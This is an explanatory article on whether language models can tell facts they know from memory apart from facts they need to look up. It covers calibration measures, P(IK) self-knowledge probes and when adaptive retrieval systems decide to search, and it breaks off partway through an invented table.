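# Can language models tell what they could look up from what they actually know?

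## What is the difference between knowing something and being able to look it up?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece and picks one. The probabilities come from billions of numerical weights, which the developer sets by training the program on an enormous amount of text. Much of the factual content of that text ends up in the weights, so a model can name the capital of France without being given a document. Researchers call what a model can produce this way its parametric knowledge, because the weights are also called parameters. "Memory" is a reasonable everyday word for it.

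Most widely used models can now also answer by retrieval, which means sending a query to a web search engine, or to a fixed collection such as a company's files, and reading the text that comes back. A student who has learned the periodic table and a student who owns a chemistry book can both give the atomic number of tin. The difference between them is often unimportant, but it matters when the book is slow to consult or has a misprint, or when somebody asks the student how they know.

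Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that a model still needs to know what it knows, even if it can look anything up. Search solves a storage problem, they say, because the model no longer has to hold every fact. But it also creates a control problem, because the model has to decide when to search and how far to trust a page that contradicts the answer it would have given on its own.

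### What it means for a model to know a fact

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes encoding a fact from knowing it. The paper counts a fact as encoded if the model can supply the answer when given the original passage up to the point where the answer would come. It counts the fact as known only if the model can also answer four questions about it, two in each direction, such as "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" The model must answer each of the four correctly more than half the time.

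One study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two leading models of 2025, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them when they had to answer without reasoning first. Letting models reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly.

The same model can answer a question correctly in one wording and fail in another, or succeed on six tries out of eight. It is therefore useful to measure what a model knows as a probability, the chance that it answers a question correctly given the wording and the time it has to reason. Researchers estimate this probability by turning search off and checking the model's answers. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) uses the simplest method, a yes-or-no label that counts a question as known to a model if its answer without retrieval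 matches the reference answer. By that test, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with public weights, knew 18.5% of the questions. Repeated runs give a finer estimate but take more compute.

### What happens when a model searches

A model can only write text, so it starts a search by writing a request in a fixed format, which the software around the model detects and carries out. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, shows the following steps in a search for the birth date of the mathematician Claude Shannon.

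1. The model receives the user's question together with a description of the search tool, and either starts answering or decides to search.
2. If it searches, it writes a structured call containing a query. Here the query is "claude shannon birth date".
3. Anthropic's servers run the query. They put the results immediately after the call, within the same turn, as Anthropic's *Server tools* describes. Each result has a title, an address, a date and the content of the page.
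4. The model carries on writing, with the results now part of the text it reads. It can search again or answer.
5. The answer carries citations, each with a link and up to 150 characters of the cited page.

OpenAI, which develops the GPT models, has a similar system. Its models choose whether to search, and its reasoning models can also open a page or look for a phrase within one. The system logs each action, and developers can request the full list of pages the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of pages it cites.

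In step 4, the weights process the question and the search results together, so the next word can depend on both retrieved text and memory. The reply in the Shannon exchange opens with "Based on the search results", but the model could probably have written the date without searching. Anthropic lists established facts among the things Claude answers without a search, and a famous mathematician's birth date looks like one. We can tell from the log that a search took place, but not whether the answer depended on it.

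Searching also costs money. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 searches, and the customer pays again for the results as input. The Shannon exchange took 6,039 tokens of input (a token is a word or part of a word) to establish one date. A search can also find nothing, in which case the model receives an empty list and no error message, because the call technically succeeded.

### Four separate judgements

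A model with a memory and a search tool has to judge four things that discussions of "knowing what you know" tend to treat as one.

- **k**: the chance of a right answer from memory.
- **s**: the chance of a right answer with search. This covers the whole process, from writing a sensible query to reading the results correctly.
- **s − k**: the search gain. It can be negative.
- **The source report**: where the answer came from, once the model has given it.

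*SearchHorizonBench* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) illustrates the middle two with a question about Leonard Nathan's birthplace. Starting from the same saved point, a model answered four times without searching further and four times with permission to search. It was right once without further searching and all four times when it was allowed to search. That gives rough estimates of 0.25 for k, 1.0 for s and 0.75 for the gain. Four runs each is very few, and the researchers chose the case as an illustration, but it shows that a search gain compares two courses of action, of which a model in ordinary use takes only one.

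Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, make nearly the same distinction in different terms. A model has a *need* for a tool when its unaided answer falls below an acceptable standard, and the tool's *utility* is the model's score with the tool minus its score without it. They point out that need depends only on the model and the task, while utility also depends on the tool. A model could in principle work out k by introspection, but to work out s it must also predict what a search engine will return and how it will interpret the results.

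Even the abilities behind k and s come apart. Google's FACTS benchmarks, which Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe, test models on one set of questions from memory and on another set with a search tool. From memory GPT-5.1 scored 43.2% and the smaller GPT-5 mini 16.0%. With search the order flipped, to 62.4% against 67.9%. (The two sets contain different questions, so subtracting one score from the other does not give a search gain.)

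Knowing a lot is also different from judging the limits of that knowledge well. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall from an independent evaluation company, reports both accuracy and a "hallucination rate", the share of a model's responses, excluding correct ones, that are wrong answers rather than partial answers or admissions of ignorance. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

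Wu and colleagues found a model that roughly fits the pattern of judging k well and the gain badly: GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights. On a task about describing real-world entities, its statements about whether it needed help were fairly accurate, but its searches poorly matched the cases where searching improved the answer. The source report can go wrong independently of these judgments, since a model may search at the right moment, answer correctly, and still misstate whether its answer came from memory or from the search.

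### When a search is worth its cost

If a correct answer is worth v and a search costs c, the rule is to search when

v × (s − k) > c

that is, when the value of a correct answer times the search gain exceeds the cost of searching. Take a correct answer to be worth 20 cents, the figure that Ning and colleagues use in an example of their own, and a search to cost 1 cent, which is Anthropic's fee without the extra tokens. The gain then has to exceed 0.05, or five percentage points. Here are three invented cases.

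| Question | k | s | Search gain | Value of the gain | Cost of searching | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A half-remembered fact | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 5 cents | 1 cent | Search |
| A well-known fact | 0.95 | 0.93 | −0.02 | −0.4 cents | 1 cent | Answer from memory |
| An obscure fact that hardly any page records | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.6 cents | 1 cent | Abstain |

When people imagine a model using search sensibly, they usually picture it looking up a fact it half remembers. The model is unsure, the web is more likely to have the right answer, and the benefit of searching is five times the downside.

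The well-known fact has a negative gain because searching can lead a model to abandon a correct answer. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes two ways this can happen. The model can trust a page that contradicts its correct memory, or the search can return nothing and the model answers "insufficient information" instead. Even if neither ever happened, searching would help very little, because k is already 0.95. Wu and colleagues make the general point that the benefit of a tool cannot exceed the shortfall without it, so the gain is at most 1 − k.

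The model is almost certainly wrong about the obscure fact from memory, so a policy of "search when confidence is low" would search here before anywhere else. But searching raises the chance of success by only three points, which is worth 0.6 cents, and a search costs 1 cent. At these prices, no search can pay for itself when k is above 0.95. But a low k is never enough to justify a search, because it shows only that there is room for a search to help, not whether it will.

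Low confidence sometimes comes from an ambiguous question rather than missing facts. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish these two sources of uncertainty and recommend retrieval or more training only for a lack of knowledge. If a user asks who won the election without saying which one, a search can't determine which election they mean.

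The rule above decides only whether to search. Whether to answer the question about the obscure fact at all depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose the penalty is 5 cents. Then a guess from memory is worth 0.05 × 20 − 0.95 × 5 = −3.75 cents on average, and searching and then answering is worth −4 cents. Saying "I don't know" is worth 0 cents, so it is the best option. (The penalty also makes each avoided error more valuable, but not by enough to change any verdict in the table.) With no penalty, guessing is never worse than abstaining. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, following earlier work by Kalai and colleagues, note that most benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers and so reward a model for guessing. AA-Omniscience is an exception. It deducts as much for a wrong answer as it grants for a right one, so a guess gains points on average only when k is above 0.5.

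The conclusion about the obscure fact assumes that the model will answer no matter what the search returns. Reliably telling a successful search from a failed one is hard, but a model that could do it could search, answer only in the 8% of cases where it had the right answer, and come out 0.6 cents ahead.

### How to score a model's confidence

The discussion so far has treated k as a known number, but in practice the model, or a system around it, has to estimate it. The estimate can come from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer, or from verbalized confidence, where the model states a figure such as "80% sure". It can also come from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. These signals can disagree for the same answer, so researchers need ways to measure how good each is.

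Confidence scores are calibrated if, among answers given a confidence of p, a fraction p are correct. For example, out of 100 answers given a confidence of 0.7, 70 should be correct. Three measures are standard, and we can compare them using three hypothetical models that answer the same ten questions and each get six right.

- The *flat* model reports a confidence of 0.6 every time.
- The *graded* model reports 0.8 on five answers, of which four are right, and 0.4 on the other five, of which two are right.
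- The *inflated* model reports 0.95 on each of its six right answers and 0.85 on each of its four wrong ones.

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. The flat and graded models have no gaps, so their ECE is 0. The inflated model has a gap of 0.05 on six answers and 0.85 on four, so its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37. The result depends on the choice of bins. With all ten answers in a single bin, the inflated model's ECE falls to 0.31.

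**The Brier score** is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. For the flat model, each right answer contributes (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and each wrong one 0.6² = 0.36, which averages to 0.24 over six right and four wrong. The graded model gets 0.20 and the inflated model 0.29. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the score combines calibration with resolution, meaning how well the confidence levels separate answers into groups with different success rates. The graded model beats the flat one because it has better resolution, even though both are perfectly calibrated.

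**AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the confidence scores, not their values. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Every pair from the flat model is a tie, so it scores 0.5, the same as chance. The graded model has 24 possible pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12, equal confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 2, so the model scores 17/24, or 0.71. The inflated model gives the right answer higher confidence in every pair, so it scores 1.

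| Invented model | ECE (0 is best) | Brier score (0 is best) | AUROC (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Graded | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Inflated | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1 |

The flat model is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding when to search. It gives every question the same score, so any threshold sends either all ten questions to the search engine or none of them. The inflated model is poorly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.9 would sort its answers perfectly if someone knew to set it there. The decision rule fails when it uses this model's raw confidence, because a question with a true k of 0 gets a score of 0.85, which makes a search with an 80% chance of success look worse than not searching.

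A well-calibrated model that is only moderately good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones has to withhold many right answers to avoid most of its errors. Yona and colleagues simulated such a model, with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. To cut the error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its correct ones. A model with a search tool could look those questions up instead, but it would then run unnecessary searches for about half of the questions it already had right.

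Developers rarely publish any of these figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

A model can estimate its overall chance of success well and still miss the gain from searching. Ning and colleagues ask for two forecasts per question, one for each course of action, and show that the average Brier score of the pair splits exactly into three parts: the squared error in the overall level of success, a quarter of the squared error in the gain, and random variation that no forecast can remove. In the earlier example of the half-remembered fact, k is 0.55 and s is 0.80. If a model forecasts 0.675 for both, it gets the level exactly right but misses the gain completely. Its Brier score is 0.219, where a perfect forecast would get 0.204. The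 difference is small, but the forecast implies that searching is pointless when it is the right thing to do. Something similar happened in their experiments, where recalibration improved the Brier score by 16% but left the prediction of gains about as poor as before.

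## How well do models judge what they can answer from memory?

The rule for when to search requires an estimate of k, the chance of a right answer from memory, before the model answers. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a language model could estimate k itself. They used four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, mostly before the further training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant.

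### P(True) and P(IK)

P(True) is the probability that a model assigns to a particular answer being right. Measuring it requires no extra training. The model first answers a question such as "Who was the first president of the United States?" Researchers then present the question again with that answer, ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, and read off the probability of "(A)". Without worked examples in the prompt, scores were typically close to 50%, which is little help in judging whether an answer is right. With 20 examples, the scores were reasonably calibrated, and answers that the largest model scored above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers overall.

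The model also judged its short answers more accurately when it was shown five of its own attempts before being asked about one of them. If five attempts to name the third US president produce Monroe, Jefferson, Adams, Jefferson and Washington, the variation is evidence that the model is unsure.

The model predicts P(IK), short for "I know", from the question alone, so P(IK) is the closer match to k. Kadavath and colleagues drew 30 answers at random from the model for each trivia question. If 20 were right, they put the question into the training data 20 times labeled "I know" and 10 times labeled "I don't know". They then attached a small extra output to the model and trained it to predict the label. They also tried having the model write its confidence as a percentage, but dropped the idea after early experiments showed no major benefit.

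P(IK) was very well calibrated on new trivia questions. The table shows how the 52-billion-parameter model did on sums, the last word of a story passage (LAMBADA), short Python programs and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The broader training covered every task in the table except GSM8K.

| Test questions | AUROC, trivia training only | AUROC, broader training | Brier score, trivia training only | Brier score, broader training |
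|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python programs | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, the model ranked arithmetic questions in nearly the right order, but its Brier score shows that its probabilities were inaccurate. On LAMBADA, its Brier score was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by assigning 50% to every question. It gave nearly every LAMBADA question a low P(IK), so a system that searched whenever P(IK) fell below a threshold chosen on trivia would have searched on almost all of them.

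A score like this could also be accurate if the model had learned only which questions are hard for everybody, and nothing about itself. To check, the researchers trained P(IK) on two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, that had learned from different text. They then compared scores on the 650 trivia questions that only A got right and the 826 that only B got right. A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on its own successes and 0.408 on B's. B's was 0.477 on its own and 0.409 on A's. These gaps of about six percentage points show some self-knowledge, but perfect self-knowledge would have made them much larger. P(IK) seems to have mostly picked up general difficulty, which is still a decent stand-in for k but fails on questions where one model's memory differs from another's.

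### When the answer is in front of the model

The models were trained to predict P(IK), the probability that they know the answer to a question, using only questions without accompanying text. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the largest model put this probability at 18%. Placing a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised the estimate to 78%.

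Kadavath and colleagues repeated the test on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that come with relevant Wikipedia articles, and cut any article that was too long for the model to read. The average score rose, and it rose more with short articles, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

P(IK) therefore estimates the chance of a right answer given everything the model has to go on, so it measures memory alone only when the prompt contains just the question. For a model with a search tool, the score is useful both before and after a search. It can stand in for k beforehand, then help to judge whether the results are good enough to answer from. It can't provide s, the chance of success with search, because that requires predicting what the search will return. A score of 78% also doesn't show whether the confidence comes from the weights or from the article.

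P(IK) might rise with any text that looks relevant. The trivia test can't rule this out, because every article was on topic and the experiment tracked P(IK), not whether accuracy rose by as much. A companion test on GSM8K gives some evidence against it. P(IK) rose as the researchers revealed more of a correct solution and fell when they added a hint from a different problem. Hints that led to a wrong answer scored lower than good ones but still misled the model somewhat, and a web page that is on topic but wrong closely resembles those hints.

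### Familiar names

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) partly explains what produces such a signal inside Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. The paper uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activations down into many separate "features", only a few of which are active at any moment.

They first asked the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Then they looked for features active at the end of the name. Some responded almost only to known names and others almost only to unknown ones, across all four categories. LeBron James activated the "known" feature, while a made-up player called Wilson Brown and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the "unknown" one.

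These features affect whether the model answers or refuses. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smallest model 100 questions about unknown names while raising the "unknown" feature, a technique called steering. The model refused almost every time. When they edited the weights so that nothing in the network could write to that feature, refusals became much rarer. Raising the "known" feature made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

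In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a related circuit appears to make refusal the default. Features that promote "I can't answer" become active for almost any user request. They stay active for an unknown name like Michael Batkin, but a familiar one like Michael Jordan suppresses them. The model can recognize a name, though, without knowing the fact in question. When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it credited him with a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. For a less famous researcher, it said it couldn't name one. If this is typical, models should be especially bad at judging whether they know obscure facts about famous people, because everything about the question except the answer is familiar.

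### Facts that a model holds but never says

A model can also fail to produce something that its weights do contain. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure this by treating knowledge as a matter of ranking. They pair each right answer to a question with each plausible wrong one and compute

K = (pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score) / (all pairs)

The score can be external, such as the probability that the model writes the answer, or P(True). Or it can be internal, computed by a probe from the model's activations. If the internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external one, the model has hidden knowledge.

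One example is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58. The answer is Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. The two right and four wrong candidate answers form eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Ranking the candidates by the model's probability of writing them put three pairs in the right order, ranking by P(True) put five, and ranking by the probe's score put all eight.

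Gekhman and colleagues asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They measured how often correct answers scored higher than incorrect ones. This measure, K, was on average 40% higher when a probe scored answers from the model's internal states than with the best score based on its outputs, though the gap varied from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Calderon and colleagues also found that much larger models encode more facts than they recall.

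The researchers had to add the right answer to the list themselves, and the probe had learned from other questions with marked answers, so these results don't show that the model "really" knew those answers and should have skipped the search. Using the probe to choose from the model's own 1,000 attempts raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. With the true answer added to the list, accuracy reached 32.0%. The decision to search should still depend on how likely the model is to produce the right answer. But a page of search results also puts the right name in front of the model, much as the researchers did, so knowledge that the model can't reliably produce might be more useful for checking a result than for answering alone.

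### Does confidence decide whether a model answers?

A model could have a good confidence signal that doesn't affect its behavior. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They turned 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, into multiple-choice questions with four options.

In the first phase, the model had to pick an answer, and the researchers measured its confidence as the probability it gave that choice, rescaled to improve calibration. In the second phase, they added a fifth option, to abstain. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, confidence in the first phase predicted abstention in the second. Confidence had about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily a retrieval system could find relevant text. Ten extra points of confidence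 cut the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was 77%.

The third phase used steering, which requires access to a model's activations, so the researchers switched to Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activations separately over 25 high-confidence questions and 25 low-confidence ones, then took the difference between the two averages. Subtracting this difference while the model worked on 500 other questions raised the abstention rate from 28.2% to 66.5%, and adding it lowered the rate to 7.0%.

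This is good evidence that something in the activations controls abstention, but it's less clear that it is purely confidence. Kumaran and colleagues chose the 50 questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the abstain option, so the direction they found may partly represent abstaining itself. Their statistical analysis attributes 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in the decision rule. But their measure of the shift includes the probability of abstaining, which is very close to the outcome it is supposed to explain. The first two phases avoid this problem because the researchers recorded confidence before abstaining was an option.

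Acting on confidence also doesn't help much if the confidence is a poor guide to which answers are right. Gemma answered a third of the questions at one extreme of steering and 93% at the other, yet its accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.62 for telling right answers from wrong ones, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

### Stated confidence

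If users see a model's confidence at all, they mostly see it in words. Kumaran and colleagues also asked each of their four models to rate its answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings correlated only weakly (0.3 to 0.4) with the probability-based measure and were worse than it at separating right answers from wrong ones. But they improved predictions of abstention based on the probabilities alone, so abstention seems to depend on both signals.

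In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of inflated confidence ratings in two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. When the answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it in the transcript with the correct one and asked for the rating again. In some cases the rating dropped sharply, even though the answer was now correct. The researchers used these cases to trace which parts of the network raise the rating.

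The effect came from a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. About 3,000 connections, under 0.6% of the total, reproduced most of the signal, and cutting them removed 74–79% of it. In Qwen, only three of the top ten components were also in the top ten for recalling the fact itself.

The most telling result comes from a control in which Zhao and colleagues replaced wrong answers that Qwen had given, such as that the politician Henry Feilden was an architect. They substituted the truth, a plausible wrong answer ("priest") or nonsense ("board game"), and their measure of the model's preference for high ratings fell by an average of 8.50, 7.71 and 8.68 respectively. The model's confidence depended on the answer being its own, and hardly on whether the replacement was true. In cases outside the set they selected for this test, however, the true answer raised confidence,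 and the ten most important components were entirely different, so these models do have some components that respond to truth.

Turning down the overconfidence components improved calibration a lot. In Llama, on PopQA questions, ECE fell from 0.570 to 0.063 at a moderate strength and to 0.020 at a slightly higher one. But the Brier score got worse between those two settings, from 0.146 to 0.161, which suggests that the further improvement in calibration came from making the ratings more alike. A standard statistical correction of the ratings, with no access to the network, reached an ECE of 0.008, so the intervention is more valuable as evidence about the mechanism than as a fix.

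How a model has to express doubt also affects how often it claims false certainty. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B short puzzles, such as one about a pencil in one of three boxes. On the 300 puzzles whose clues left the answer open, the model wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when it could choose its own wording, 27% when it could say "I don't know", and 80% when it had to give a score from 1 to 5.

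This model defaults to certainty unless a small group of features overrides it. Suppressing 20 of them reduced correct expressions of uncertainty from 99% to zero. Strengthening them corrected 32 of 34 errors in wording and 30 of 82 failures to abstain, but only 1 of 241 overconfident scores. The puzzles test reasoning from given clues rather than memory, and Mazzaccara and colleagues note that larger models and step-by-step reasoning reduce overconfidence. Even so, a model can represent uncertainty correctly internally and still give a confidence score of 5 out of 5.

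Asking a model whether it knows something can be unreliable. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal, but said it didn't know when the same question began with "Do you know the answer?" On another question, the model said it didn't know when asked the question directly, but made up a detailed answer when asked whether it knew.

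### Accuracy and willingness to abstain

A model can make fewer errors by knowing more or by answering fewer questions, and benchmark scores often don't separate the two. GPT-4o's results from the first two phases of Kumaran and colleagues' experiment show how much the choice of score matters. The last two columns use scoring methods from Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience test, the hallucination rate and right answers minus wrong ones.

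| GPT-4o | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering | Hallucination rate | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must answer | 63.7% | 36.3% | 0% | 63.7% | 100% | 27.4 |
| May abstain | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 19% | 16.6 |

The option to abstain greatly reduced GPT-4o's hallucination rate but also lowered its score when wrong answers were subtracted from right ones. The model lost about 34 points of right answers to avoid 23 points of wrong ones. It would have got roughly 60% of the questions it declined right, so guessing would have improved its score.

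The model's confidence scores should have allowed it to choose much better which questions to answer. On a separate set of questions, the scores had an AUROC of 0.90. By a rough calculation that assumes bell-shaped scores, if the model had withheld the 56.6% of answers with the lowest confidence, about 94% of the rest would have been right. The poor selection was partly due to the prompt, which warned that some questions might have no correct option (they all had one) and that it was better to be safe than sorry.

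Models also differ widely in how often they abstain. With the same prompt, the four models in the main analysis abstained on between 27% and 82% of questions, and a fifth, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on 4%. A model that answered "I don't know" to every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, so the most accurate model does not necessarily have the lowest hallucination rate, and on AA-Omniscience it did not.

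In the final phase of the experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told the models exactly how cautious to be. The model should answer if its confidence was above a given threshold and otherwise ask an all-knowing model for help, which is closer to a search than to a refusal. Leaving out a correction for question difficulty, the threshold at which GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or ask for help was

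threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both in percent. At a confidence of 80% this gives 46%. So when the instructions were to ask for help only below 46%, GPT-4o still asked about half the time on questions where its confidence was 80%. A model that used a search tool this way would look up a great many things it already knew.

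## How can a system decide when to search?

An adaptive retrieval system computes a signal, compares it with a threshold, and either searches or lets the model answer from memory. It can compute the signal from the question alone, a draft of the answer or the model's internal activations. Most signals are estimates of k, the chance of a right answer from memory, but the value of a search also depends on s, the chance of a right answer with search.

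### Deciding from the question alone

An early method decided when to search by how popular a question's subject is. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (*When Not to Trust Language Models*, 2022) built PopQA, 14,000 questions made by filling templates such as "Who was the director of …?" with entries from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They measured popularity by the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, correctly answered about 35% of all questions from memory but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects.

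Their method compares the subject's page views with a threshold. If the views fall below it, the system retrieves one paragraph from Wikipedia and places it before the question. The researchers chose a separate threshold for each type of question to maximize accuracy on a development set. Some types of question are easier to guess than others. For example, models can often guess a person's nationality from the name, but they can't guess a film's director from the title.

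When the system retrieved a paragraph for every question, GPT-3 went from wrong to right on 17% of them and from right to wrong on 10%. The paragraph contained the correct answer in 88% of the first group and 14% of the second, so bad retrieval explains most of the new errors. The best adaptive setup reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points more than the best setup that treated all questions alike. Small models gained little from adaptive retrieval because their memory was rarely better than the retrieved paragraph, so they searched almost every time.

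Page views measure how much attention a subject gets, not how well known a particular fact about it is, so this method will tend to skip the search for an obscure fact about a famous person. The "known name" features inside Gemma have the same weakness. The method also needs a question with one identifiable subject.

In *Adaptive-RAG*, Jeong, Baek and colleagues (2024) replaced page views with a classifier, a small language model of 770 million parameters that reads the question and picks one of three strategies: no retrieval, one retrieval, or several rounds of retrieval with reasoning in between. To label the training questions, they ran all three strategies on each one and recorded the simplest that gave the right answer. If all three failed, they chose the label by dataset, assigning one retrieval to datasets of simple questions and several to datasets whose questions combine facts from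 different documents.

The classifier picked the labeled strategy 54.5% of the time. It did worst on questions that needed no retrieval, recognizing only 31% of them. With a 3-billion-parameter model writing the answers, the results were:

| Strategy | Right answers | Time per question (one retrieval = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Always retrieve once | 38.9% | 1.0 |
| Always retrieve in several rounds | 43.7% | 8.8 |
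| Adaptive-RAG | 42.1% | 3.6 |
| Adaptive-RAG with a perfect classifier | 49.9% | 2.1 |

Most of the time saved came from avoiding searches with several rounds of retrieval, which took 27 seconds compared with 3 for a single retrieval. The classifier chose no retrieval for only 8.6% of questions. Its fallback labels also train it to search on the questions where every kind of search had failed.

### Deciding while the model writes

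A long answer may need several searches, and the original question doesn't reveal what all of them should be about. FLARE, which Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, introduced, makes a separate decision for every sentence:

1. The model drafts the next sentence without any new documents.
2. The system checks the probability that the model gave to each token in the draft.
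3. If every token is above the threshold, the sentence stays.
4. If any token is below it, the system turns the draft into a query, retrieves documents, and has the model write the sentence again.

Suppose the model drafts "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania" but assigns low probability to the university's name. Searching for the whole sentence could return pages that reinforce the error (he attended the University of Delaware). FLARE therefore removes the low-probability words from the query or turns them into a question, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?"

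On questions that combine two facts, GPT-3.5 got 28.2% right without retrieval, 39.4% with one retrieval at the start and 51.0% with FLARE. Jiang and colleagues also tried instructing the model to write a search command whenever it needed to search, which is close to how today's models call a search tool, and it got 42.4% right. On yes-or-no questions that need common sense, such as whether a pear would sink in water, one retrieval at the start lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 68.6%. FLARE raised it to 77.3%, but performed worse when it searched for more than half of the sentences.

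If a system searches whenever any token's probability falls below the threshold, longer sentences are more likely to trigger a search. If each token had an independent 5% chance of falling below the threshold, a 20-token sentence would trigger a search 64% of the time. A token can also have a low probability because there are several good ways to phrase something. DRAGIN, a later system built on the same idea, ignores common function words for this reason.

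In *Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023), the model signals whether to search as part of the text it writes. It does this with special "reflection tokens" added to the vocabulary of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. One group of these tokens signals whether to retrieve. The others grade whether a passage is relevant, whether it supports the sentence the model just wrote, and how useful the answer is. The system searches if the "yes, retrieve" token's share of the total probability of all the retrieval tokens exceeds a threshold. Asai and colleagues set this threshold at 0.2 for most tasks to encourage searching, and at 0 for a task that required citations. After a search, the model writes one continuation for each retrieved passage, and the system uses the grades to choose among them.

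GPT-4 made the training labels by judging whether web documents would help produce a better response. A smaller model learned to imitate those judgments and annotated 150,000 training examples. No step tested what Llama 2 itself could answer, so the retrieval token mostly reflects whether a request looks like the kind that needs documents. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 54.9% on PopQA's rare subjects, compared with 38.2% for plain Llama 2 with retrieval, but grading and selecting passages could account for much of the difference.

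### Comparing several answers to one question

The simplest way to estimate k for a particular model is to ask it the same question several times with some randomness in its choice of words. A model asked ten times who composed the opera *The Wreckers* might answer "Ethel Smyth" six times, "Benjamin Britten" three times and "Arthur Sullivan" once. One measure of consistency is the share of pairs of answers that agree. Ten answers make 45 pairs, of which 15 are Smyth with Smyth and 3 are Britten with Britten, so the score is 18/45 = 0.40.

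Whether 0.40 is low enough to justify a search depends on how the model does on other questions with similar scores. A developer can find out by running 100 questions with known answers twice, once with search and once without. Here are some invented results.

| Agreement score | Questions | Right from memory | Right with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1 | 40 | 36 | 33 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 20 | 12 | 14 |
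| 0.2 to 0.5 | 20 | 6 | 12 |
| Below 0.2 | 20 | 2 | 4 |

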